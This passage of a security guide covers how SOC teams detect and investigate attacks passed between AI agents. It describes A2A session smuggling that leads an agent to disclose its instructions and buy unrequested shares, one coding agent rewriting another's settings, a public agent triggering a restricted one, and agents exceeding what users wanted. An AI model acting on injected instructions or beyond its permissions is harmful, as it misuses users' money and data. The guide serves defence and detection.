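The rule about the source's authority produces more false alarms, because helpdesk agents exist to do things that users cannot. For example, somebody who asks for a password reset usually has no permission to reset passwords. The SIEM therefore needs a list of actions that less privileged people may request, such as a reset of their own password. Any other action should require a request from somebody who could have performed it directly. Copying a restricted ticket would not be on the list, and the administrator's request to categorise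 ticket B would not cover it.

### Extra turns in an A2A session

In the ServiceNow test, the instruction went from the agent delegating the work to the agent receiving it. Instructions can also go the other way. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. An agent delegates a task over A2A to a malicious remote agent, which uses the open session to send back further instructions before returning the expected answer.

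Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The financial assistant's log showed the news request at row 10, the smuggled exchange in rows 11 to 27, and the final answer at row 28.

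In the other demonstration, the request was at row 7 and the answer at row 12. The four rows between them recorded actions that ended with the purchase of ten shares the user had not asked for. The researchers could see all this in a developer interface, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary.

A delegation chain that records only who delegated to whom would be misleading here. It would run from the user to the financial assistant to the research assistant, and would link the share purchase directly to the user's request. To show where the purchase came from, the log has to record every reply from another agent as a possible source of instructions.

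A SIEM rule could flag any sensitive tool call that an agent makes after delegating a task and before receiving the final answer. This rule would have caught the share purchase but not the disclosures, which happened entirely in messages to the research assistant. To detect the disclosures, a team could compare the number of turns with the usual number for the two agents, and scan outgoing messages for the delegating agent's instructions or earlier conversations. A long exchange is only weak evidence, since benign research agents ask questions too.

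Unit 42 recommends that the first agent's software record the purpose of the original request and keep checking whether the remote agent's messages still relate to it. If the user asked for news, an instruction to buy shares is clearly unrelated. A question about which shares the user owns is harder to judge, because the answer could help the remote agent choose relevant news. Unit 42 gives no error rates for this check. For sensitive actions, it prefers approval through a separate channel.

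The group had not seen the attack outside its own tests and says it found no flaw in A2A itself. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, so a company should monitor sessions with outside agents first. Signed agent cards help exclude impostors but do not protect against a genuine agent that an attacker has taken over.

### One coding agent changing another's settings

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, and both can usually write to the project's files. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, which security researcher Johann Rehberger published in September 2025, shows how a prompt injection could lead GitHub Copilot to change Claude Code's settings. When the developer next opened Claude Code, it would load the changes and could run an attacker's code. Claude Code could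 then change Copilot's settings.

After Rehberger reported earlier attacks, some vendors had already stopped agents from changing their own settings without permission. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a short comment on Rehberger's post, Willison (2025) points out that this protection fails when several agents share an environment. Microsoft decided that Rehberger's demonstration was not severe enough to need an immediate fix, though it might improve its protections. Coding agents have changed a lot since then, so a team should test the versions it uses.

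This kind of escalation leaves a gap in the delegation chain. Copilot's session ends after an ordinary file edit, and Claude Code's session may begin days later with an ordinary request. The only connection is the file, so an endpoint tool should watch the files that control each agent:

| File | What it controls | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/settings.json` | Copilot's settings, along with many for the editor | Approval prompts turned off |
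| `.vscode/mcp.json`, `.mcp.json` | Connectors for Copilot and Claude Code | A new connector or start command |
| `.claude/settings.local.json`, `.gemini/settings.json` | Settings for Claude Code and Google's Gemini agent | A command added to the approved list |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Commands that the editor can run for the project | A new or altered command |
| `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | Standing instructions that agents read | New directions about tools, approvals or outside addresses |

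The rule should fire when the process writing to one of these files belongs to a different agent from the one that uses the file. It also has to cover any program the writing agent starts, because coding agents often edit files through shell commands. Some of these files exist in the user's home folder as well as in the project.

Developers often ask an agent to update `AGENTS.md`, and downloading a colleague's changes can rewrite any file in the project. A SOC can reduce the noise from these routine edits by alerting only on the changes listed in the table. Instruction files are harder to judge automatically because they contain ordinary prose. For these files, the simplest check is to show the developer what has changed before the next agent starts. Recording a fingerprint of each file at the start of every session would also let an analyst trace a strange action back to the edit that caused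 it.

Rehberger suggests that agents should ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot. That would protect most of the files in the table, but not `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Willison responded that he should run his agents in a locked-down container, but two agents that share a project folder inside it can still change each other's files.

### A public agent that could start a restricted one

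*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar Security, describes a more recent case, a weakness in the GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which many developers use to build agents. One of the repository's agents sorted code changes proposed by the public. Another was reserved for trusted people on the project, who could start it by posting a comment.

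The public-facing agent commented through a user account with Collaborator status, one of the statuses allowed to start the restricted agent. In a replica of the repository's setup, Lisichkin showed that text in a proposed change could lead the public agent to post a comment that started the restricted one. GitHub correctly identified the account that posted the comment, but the check did not cover whose text had led the agent to post it.

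The restricted agent's token could edit comments and submit reviews. Lisichkin describes how an attacker could use it to fake an approval by editing a comment so that a maintainer appeared to request an automated review, then posting a favourable result. An analyst who read only the discussion page could easily believe it, but the record of automated jobs would contain no such review, because nobody had run one.

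Google hardened the repository but did not pay a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code. Soon after finding the first weakness, Lisichkin found another in a newly added pair of agents. The first agent analysed issues reported by the public, and its comments could start the second, which wrote fixes and could access Google Cloud credentials. Lisichkin reported this on June 5, 2026, and Google confirmed on July 21 that it had fixed the problem. Google said an internal review step before code reached the codebase reduced the impact.

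Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The weakness was in a live repository, but Lisichkin tested the attack in a replica and reports no damage to the real project. Other people had already tried prompt injections on the repository's public agent, so attackers could plausibly have found the same route.

This form of escalation is among the easiest to detect. If a company keeps an inventory of the accounts its agents use, a rule can flag any of those accounts that starts a job reserved for people. Almost no cases should be harmless, so blocking the job is better than sending an alert. Lisichkin also recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, instead of a person's account, and keeping human review before anyone merges code.

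### A guardrail that stopped the attacks

Prompt filters can stop some of these attacks before one agent passes them to another. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes tests on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service in which a supervisor agent can divide a request among specialised agents. The researchers used Amazon's sample application for managing energy use, which has one supervisor and three other agents. They acted as an ordinary user with access to the chatbot.

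With Bedrock's protections off, researchers got the specialised agents to describe their instructions and tools. They also got one agent to create a false support ticket asking for a refund, although its ticket tool was meant for problems with solar panels. Turning on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated.

ServiceNow's protection did not stop Costello's attack, but the two tests don't show which company has the better filter because they used different attacks. The Bedrock attacker typed into the chat, while Costello's instructions were in a ticket that an agent read later. Unit 42 also doesn't report trying to adapt its attacks to the guardrail or measuring how often the guardrail blocked harmless requests.

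Companies that use Bedrock should turn the guardrail on, but they still need logs of what the agents send one another in case an attack gets past the guardrail. In the refund test, the tool's log contained the attacker's text, and a check on the ticket's contents could have flagged a request for money from an agent that deals with solar panels.

### Recording the whole chain

For each handoff, the log should name both agents and include the full message, any replies, the credential and the trace ID. It should also list the outside texts the sending agent read and who wrote them. In the ServiceNow test, that list would have contained ticket B and the low-privileged user's name. Without the list, the SIEM can't compare that user's authority with the administrator's.

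Common agent software doesn't supply such a record by default. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, list eight requirements for safe delegation, including authority that the company can trace to a person, permissions that only shrink at each handoff, and a complete audit log. They found that three popular kits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of the eight by default. MCP's authorization specification fully or partly met some of them, but did not provide the full audit log or a way to trace authority from one agent to another. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph but only inspected the code or specification of the others. They work for VotalAI, which sells software to fill these gaps. They acknowledge that none of the three kits is presented as an authorization system.

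They also built a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools and issues a new, narrower token at each handoff. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a powerful token. The gap mostly reflects the design, since the broker allows only the delegated task and the comparison system allows everything. A real company would benefit less if it could not define its tasks so precisely.

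Narrow tokens help with detection as well as prevention. If the ticket agent had received a token that only let it categorise ticket B, the attempt to read ticket A would have failed. The log would then have contained a denied request for a restricted ticket, which is much easier to notice than a successful read by an administrator.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also argues for controls outside the model. It lists messages between agents as one of five routes to privilege escalation and proposes mandatory access control, in which central rules that the agents cannot change determine what each agent may do.

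Strict checks can prevent agents from finishing legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that compares each request with the authority passed down the chain and with what the session has already done, so it can block harmful combinations of individually allowed actions. In tests, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer. But across 949 test cases from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. A team could avoid that loss at first by running such checks in audit mode.

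### New pairings and unexpected agents

A much simpler rule flags the first time one agent delegates to another. The SIEM needs only the two agents' names and a history of handoffs, so the rule works even when the company doesn't keep full messages. It would have flagged the ticket agent's first request to the record agent and the first time the ADK's public agent started the restricted one.

New pairings are common when a company has just deployed its agents or lets an orchestrator choose freely among them. A SOC can rank the alerts by how much more the second agent can do than the first. A ticket agent that contacts a translation agent probably needs no attention, but one that contacts an agent with permission to change records does. The rule will miss an attack that uses a familiar pairing, such as Dana's invoice agent requesting a payment from the payments agent. To catch such an attack,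 the SIEM also has to check the type of request and its arguments.

The history should include agents that other agents create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent without a permission sets up and launches a second agent that has it. An agent that appears in the logs but not in the inventory should raise an alert, unless the company's software routinely creates temporary agents. In that case, the company should record which agent created each temporary agent and what permissions it received.

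*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns about agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. They may still hold the permissions they received at the start of the task, even if the company has since withdrawn them. A rule can flag tool calls whose parent session has ended, except those from work the company has scheduled to continue in the background.

### When the source cannot be recovered

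Sometimes the logs can't show who supplied an instruction. The invoice agent's log shows everything the model read before it contacted the payments agent, but not which passage led it to do so.

Handoffs can remove more evidence. If Dana's honest request and a malicious PDF would lead the invoice agent to send the payments agent the same message, an analyst can't tell them apart from the payments agent's log. The analyst needs the invoice agent's log too. When the first agent belongs to another company, the analyst may not be able to get its log.

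An agent's memory causes a similar problem. An agent may save an instruction from a malicious document on Monday and use it on Thursday in a session that contains no outside text. Unless the software also saved its source, the instruction will seem to have come from the agent itself.

### Tracking where data came from

Researchers have adapted a technique called taint tracking to these problems. It labels outside text when it enters a session, then follows the label through later steps to see whether it reaches a sensitive tool. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, describes several systems that do this while the agent runs. CaMeL separates decisions about what the agent will do from the outside data it handles, and restricts how that data can influence the agent. Fides labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, then enforces rules about where it may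 go. Agent-Sentry checks whether the arguments of a sensitive call came from an untrusted source.

However, labels spread quickly. Once Dana's agent has read the supplier's email, everything it writes could depend on that email, so a strict system would label even the harmless payment as untrusted. A looser system would have to estimate which text influenced the model, and could be wrong.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to make that estimate from the logs after a session ends. Their program, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of the agent's steps and records the origin of any text the agent saves to memory. For each sensitive call, it searches the arguments for outside text, first by exact match and then by similar wording or meaning, which can find passages the agent has paraphrased.

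If nothing matches, NeuroTaint uses a language model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the outside text. In the ServiceNow test, the placeholder would replace the description of ticket B. An agent that only had to categorise a ticket would then have no reason to open ticket A, so the description was probably the cause.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved outside text reaching or influencing a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200. Fides detected 108 and wrongly flagged 106. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence it is built to detect, while Fides mainly enforces rules about which tools may receive data from which sources. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated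 paraphrasing or storage had made the original text hard to recognise.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents instead, the share of cases that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Some of the fall was probably because the stronger model ignored the malicious text, which left nothing to find. The results don't separate those cases from attacks that NeuroTaint missed.

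NeuroTaint wrongly flags 8% of harmless scenarios, which is too many to use it for alerts on every session. It seems more useful once another rule has fired and an analyst needs to know which of several documents to read first. It needs the full results of tool calls and the model's recorded reasoning, so it won't work with a log that contains only metadata. Its judgement about what the agent would have done also comes from another model and may be wrong, and Cai and colleagues caution that the confidence score is not a calibrated probability.

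For a serious incident, an analyst can get better evidence by replaying the session in an isolated copy of the system, with harmless substitutes for the tools. Because a model may act differently each time, the analyst should repeat the replay perhaps twenty times with the suspect text and twenty times without it. If the agent opens the restricted ticket in most runs with the text and in none without it, the text almost certainly caused it. If the agent opens the ticket about equally often either way, the instruction probably came from somewhere else, such as a tool description or a note in the agent's memory.

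## Testing automated detectors and setting alert thresholds

Most of the checks described so far are rules that somebody has to write for each agent and tool. An automated detector instead scores each session or tool call by how suspicious it looks, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Published detectors often exceed 90% on at least one measure. Many of them could still produce more false alarms than a SOC can investigate, because attacks are probably far rarer in a company's logs than in the researchers' test sets.

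### What each design needs

Some detectors learn templates of an agent's normal work. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns from gateway logs of harmless sessions. It works out which tools usually follow which, and splits the logs into short, recurring sequences of calls. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For a clinic's agent, a rule might link knee or arm pain to an orthopaedic referral. A new session triggers an alert if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as referring a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

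TraceAegis can learn its templates without examples of attacks, but it needs many harmless sessions from an agent that repeatedly does similar jobs. Dana's invoice agent would probably suit it, but a coding agent would keep producing new sequences.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless and attacked sessions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) presents several that use the text of each call's arguments and results. They need little compute and no access to the agent's model. However, the company has to log the full content of calls, and someone has to supply the attacked sessions for training.

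A language model can also review the session. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Visa and George Mason University, represents the session as a graph of agents, tools and the messages between them. A second model checks the graph for suspicious agents, messages or longer paths, which could help detect attacks that pass through several agents. The reviewing model needs privileged access to everything the agents do, and each review takes time and costs money.

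Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small model to review sessions. It tries to identify the first step that went wrong so the agent can return there and try again. Its training examples were failed tasks, wasted steps and agents that carried on when they should have stopped. A hijacked agent might steal a contract without making any of these mistakes, so *TrajAD* is better evidence about catching errors than about catching attackers.

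*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention weights of the agent's own model, numbers that roughly indicate how much each earlier piece of text contributed to what the model wrote next. It flags a tool call if the description of a tool the agent did not call had an unusually strong influence on it. This could catch the false rule in Dana's calendar connector, which redirects her email without the calendar tool ever running. But a company that rents a model through an online service normally can't see its attention weights, so this method is mainly for model providers and companies that run open models themselves.

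Detectors that rely on tool-call logs can't assess a step that the logs omit. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that some agent software fetches saved memories automatically, without a tool call. A poisoned memory can then influence the agent without appearing in the log, unless the runtime also records what it added to the model's context.

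### What the scores mean

Suppose a test contains 100 attacked sessions and 900 harmless ones. A detector flags 90 of the attacked sessions and 45 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacked sessions that the detector flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless sessions that it flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged sessions that are really attacked | 90 of 135, or 67% |

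All three change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sessions.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but a SOC can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect.

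### Zavrak's test of metadata and content

Zavrak's main dataset was RAS-Eval, a public collection of agent sessions in MCP format. It supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. The attacks altered the inputs to tool calls, their results, or both (82% of cases).

Zavrak encoded each session as a graph with one point for each tool call. Links joined each call to the next one and to any later call whose arguments contained text from the earlier call's result. In the metadata version, each point held the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the result. In the content version, each point held embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the arguments and the result.

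The same graph model achieved an AUROC of 0.640 from metadata and 0.917 from content. The attacks mostly changed the text inside the calls rather than the choice of tools, so the metadata contained little sign of them. This is good evidence for keeping full content at least briefly, despite the privacy risks.

The graph added little. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 from the content embeddings without the links. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. A random forest, another tree method, had an AUROC of 0.974 but caught 96.6% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.1% of harmless ones. A SOC comparing them by AUROC would see almost no difference, but at these thresholds the random forest would raise nearly three times as many false alarms.

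Zavrak also found that the way researchers divide their data into training and test sets can greatly exaggerate a detector's accuracy. The main tests used different tasks for training and testing. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random instead, the same tasks appeared in both sets, and the AUROC from metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898, or about 26 points. The model had apparently learned which tools went with which tasks in the training data. The AUROC from content rose less, by about 10 points.

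Attacks that altered only the inputs were much harder to catch. In one run, the graph model found 21 of 57, a recall of 0.368, compared with 0.869 when the attack altered both inputs and results. Swapping one account number or email address barely changes an embedding. This matters because attacks that changed a single argument succeeded most often in the MCPTox tests described earlier.

Results were also much weaker on a second dataset, ATBench, which has 999 mostly short sessions and over 2,000 tools. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.758 there, missed more than a third of the attacks and wrongly flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions.

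Even the better results may be too optimistic. Every attack in RAS-Eval targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight models, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GLM-4-Flash's style. Zavrak confirmed that metadata did not reveal which model was used, but could not rule out that content did. The detector also scores a session only after it ends, so it could help an analyst discover that Dana's agent had emailed out a contract, but could not have prevented it.

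### Why the published results can't be ranked

*AgentShield* (2026) instead adds decoy tools that no real task needs and checks the arguments of real calls. It reports no false alarms in 485 normal runs. The table compares its results with those of the other systems.

| Detector | Test | Reported result | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's XGBoost classifier | RAS-Eval | Recall 92.7%, false positive rate 7.1% | The attacks targeted one model |
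| TraceAegis | Simulated clinic agent | Precision 96.7%, recall 96.3% with the best language model | About half the test sessions were abnormal |
| TrajAD | Sessions with artificially added mistakes | Precision 82.9%, recall 82.5% | The mistakes were not attacks |
| SentinelAgent | Two case studies | No error rates | Too few cases to estimate any |
| MindGuard | Poisoned tool descriptions, with open models | Average precision of 94–99% against clean sessions | It covers only this type of attack |
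| AgentShield | 512 attack attempts per model | Caught 90.7–100% of successful attacks on commercial models | It caught only 26–37% of all attempts |

AgentShield's two recall figures differ because most attempts failed. Counting only successful attacks is reasonable for a system meant to find compromised agents, but the resulting figure can't be compared with recall that includes every attempt.

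Precision depends heavily on the share of attacks in the test. TraceAegis's figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.3% on the clinic agent. If only one session in 10,000 were abnormal, the same detector's precision would fall from 96.7% to about 0.3%, with no change in its recall or false positive rate.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including several of these. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only the evaluation of a system called Praetor tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

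The choice of harmless sessions matters nearly as much. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple classifier with an AUROC of 0.879. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 38.7% of those designed to resemble attacks. MindGuard also performed worse when the harmless sessions contained a poisoned description that the model had ignored. For one model, average precision dropped from 94.4% to 81.6%.

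### High scores that disappear on new data

Some detectors score well on a benchmark because they have learned quirks in how its data was made. AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions released in September 2026, contains many such quirks. The text "2026" appears in 74% of its harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the same classifier scored 0.520, close to guessing.

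The problem may affect newer detectors too. DriftNet, also from September 2026, was developed on AgentDrift. Its code has not been released, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the design. Their version scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. When they trained it on AgentDojo instead, it scored 0.956 there. The design can therefore work, but it needs examples from the environment where it will run.

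New tools cause similar trouble. As the researchers hid more tool names from the classifiers, one classifier's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training largely fixed this. A company that adds a connector should therefore watch for a jump in alerts and not assume that the jump means an attack.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found much the same problem in fifteen detectors that scan individual tool results for prompt injection. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and only 2.1% in AgentDojo, with the false positive rate held at 1% in both. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged the harmless message "Password updated." as an injection.

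False positive rates were more consistent. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to do so on a second agent benchmark too. Public benchmarks can therefore help a team rule out injection scanners that raise too many false alarms, but the team needs to test recall on the company's own agents.

A general-purpose model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request seems to work better on new data. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's set of instructions for this kind of review, on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDrift, without training it on either. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with a Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Claude, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift, which includes harmless cases that are harder to judge. Even a detector that needs no training can therefore need a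 different threshold for each company.

### Tests on real work

Few published detectors have been tested on production traffic. TraceAegis was tested in conditions close to production when testers at a technology company planted attacks in a working system that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 sessions with altered sequences, but the TraceAegis paper doesn't report how many false alarms the detector raised in that test.

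Anthropic has published more useful figures for the classifier in the auto mode of its own product, Claude Code. It tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from employees. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage, which uses reasoning to recheck the calls flagged by the first, reduced that to 0.4%.

Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The 52 cases were an agent's own mistakes, so the 17% may not apply to attacks. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the miss rate was 5.7%.

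In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted harder synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that this figure does not describe real traffic.

A classifier with a low error rate per call can still raise false alarms in many sessions. If it checks *n* harmless calls and wrongly blocks each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. With a rate of 0.4% and 20 calls, 7.7% of harmless sessions would have at least one false block, about the same as Zavrak's 7.1%. Liu saw this effect with one injection scanner, which wrongly flagged 30.1% of tool results but would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks.

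A false block in auto mode usually leads only to a retry, whereas a SOC alert takes up an analyst's time. At Gusto, a customer that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those denials were mistakes. Auto mode returns control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Reaching either limit is probably a better trigger for an alert than a single denial.

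### How many alerts to expect

The calculation below assumes that a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and that attackers reach 1 in 10,000 of them. Nobody has published a reliable base rate for attacks on agents, and Intezer's 0.02% is a share of alerts, not sessions. The detector is Zavrak's XGBoost classifier, and the calculation generously assumes that the classifier works as well in the company as it did on RAS-Eval.

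Ten sessions a day are attacked and 99,990 are harmless. The detector catches 10 × 0.927, or about 9 attacks. It also flags 99,990 × 0.071, or about 7,100 harmless sessions. Precision is 9.27 ÷ 7,109, or about 0.13%, so roughly one alert in 770 is real. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 74 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

The general formula, with *π* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate, is:

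```
precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)
```

For half the alerts to be real, there must be as many false alarms as attacks caught. This requires a false positive rate of *πR* ÷ (1 − *π*), or about 1 in 10,800, which is about 770 times lower than the rate Zavrak measured. Better recall would hardly help, since even perfect recall would catch less than one more attack a day.

The next table shows how precision changes with the assumed base rate.

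| Assumed base rate | Attacks a day | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 927 | 7,029 | 11.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 93 | 7,093 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 7,099 | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | About 1 | 7,100 | 0.013% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all sessions are harmless in every row. A company can therefore predict its workload quite well without knowing how often it is attacked, but it can't predict how much of that work will uncover a real attack.

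### Reducing false alarms

A sensible way to set the threshold is to start with the number of alerts analysts can read. If a team can handle 50 a day from 100,000 sessions, it can rank the sessions by score and examine the top 50, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. The team then needs to know what share of attacks the detector would rank that highly. AUROC is a poor measure of this because it averages over thresholds that no SOC could use. Liu reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is stricter than most tests but still twenty times the rate this team can handle.

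The ranking should also account for possible damage. A moderately suspicious session in which an agent paid a new account deserves attention before a very suspicious one in which the agent only read public web pages.

Combining signs from different sources can cut false alarms much further. Suppose a payment to an account not on file occurs in half of attacked sessions and in 0.5% of harmless ones. If the SOC raises an alert only when this happens and the classifier also flags the session, the 7,100 daily false alarms fall to about 36 and precision rises to about 11%. But this rule catches only about five of the ten attacks, so it is often better to use the second sign to raise an alert's priority than to require it.

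This calculation works only if the two signs are independent in harmless sessions. A genuine new supplier, for example, might have a new account and also trigger the classifier. If the classifier flagged 30% of harmless sessions with a new account, the combined rule would raise about 150 false alarms a day. Two classifiers that use the same text will often make the same mistakes, so adding a second may help less than expected. The mail service's record of an extra recipient is a better second sign because it comes from a different system and shows what happened.

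Decoy tools can provide another independent sign of an attack. No genuine task needs them, so a call to one is suspicious whatever the classifier's score. But in *AgentShield*'s tests, agents called a decoy in at most 59 of 512 attack runs on any one model, and checks on tool-call arguments caught far more. Decoys are therefore useful alongside other checks, but an agent that never calls one may still have been hijacked.

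Checking only consequential actions gives a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic's auto mode skips its classifier for file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, and runs it on actions such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

This also raises the base rate among the sessions that remain. Suppose only 5,000 of the company's 100,000 sessions send data outside the company or make a payment, but these include eight of the ten attacks. The same classifier would catch about seven attacks and raise about 350 false alarms, a precision of 2%. The two attacks outside this group would go unchecked. A team should therefore choose which sessions to check by the damage the agent could do in them, and include those with deletions and permission changes as well as payments.

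A second review stage, like the one in auto mode, can remove many of the remaining false alarms. 350 flagged sessions a day is few enough for a company to use a slower model with access to the full log and the company's rules about suppliers. The company should measure how many real attacks the second stage dismisses, since Anthropic's classifier missed more once it had a second stage.

### Testing before and after a detector goes live

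Before relying on a detector, a team can run it silently on its own traffic for a few weeks. Because attacks are rare, the share of sessions it flags will be very close to its false positive rate, so the team can estimate that rate without labelling thousands of sessions. A sudden increase in flagged sessions could come from an attack, a new tool or a software update.

The team should also plant harmless sessions that look suspicious, such as a genuine change of bank details, a contract that a user asked the agent to send, or a supplier email about how to use an AI assistant. These will be the most common false alarms analysts see. The team should test them separately, because many easy sessions can hide a high error rate on the difficult ones.

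Small tests can't show that a false positive rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95% confidence level. AgentShield's 485 clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of 0.6%, or about 600 false alarms a day at the assumed volume. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,800, a team would need about 32,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

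Recall is harder to measure on live traffic. With the assumed base rate, Zavrak's detector would miss less than one attack a day, so an analyst who read 1,000 unflagged sessions would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. The team needs planted attacks, which it can run in an isolated copy of the system. These attacks should cover all four threats and include cases where only one argument is wrong. If the detector catches 54 of 60, its true recall on attacks like these is probably between 80% and 95%.

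Planted attacks also need to succeed against the agent, because a team learns little about its detector from attacks the agent resists. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode's protection, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all of them. To test the detector rather than the model, a team can replay logs from successful attacks, or tell a test agent directly to perform the harmful action and remove that instruction from the log before the detector scores it.

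The team should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent's model, adds a connector or updates the detector. Withholding some planted cases from whoever tunes the detector makes the results more trustworthy, because a score can rise substantially when the test resembles the training data, as it did with Zavrak's random split.

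## Investigating an alert and containing an agent

Suppose a mail rule raises an alert at Dana's company because her agent has just sent the supply contract to an address that differs by one letter from Harlow Paper's. The agent may still be running and could make several more tool calls while an analyst reads the alert, so the analyst has to decide at once whether the harm is still spreading.

A June 2026 playbook from AI Investigations is written for a responder who may be alone at 3am with no background in machine learning. It ranks harm to people first, then irreversible loss of data, money and reputation. It advises revoking the agent's credentials at the services that accept them, then suspending the agent's process instead of killing it. A suspended process keeps its memory, which may hold parts of the conversation missing from the logs. Programs the agent has already started will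 keep running, so the responder has to suspend those too.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends making forensic copies before containment. But an agent that can release payments shouldn't keep running while somebody copies its disk. Suspending it first avoids most of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping harm, because a suspended agent can't act and its evidence stays in place.

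With the agent on hold, or if nothing is in progress, the investigation can follow this order:

1. Establish who acted, and decide whether the problem is a person, the agent or a stolen credential.
2. Rebuild the session, find what changed its course, and decide what to remove.
3. List every system and agent it reached, and decide how wide the containment must be.
4. Contain it with the cheapest action that stops the harm.
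5. Check what persists, and decide whether the agent can go back to work.

### Who acted

| Who acted | What the records show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The mail server has the message, the agent's log has no matching call, and Dana was signed in at her usual computer | Ask her about it and leave the agent running |
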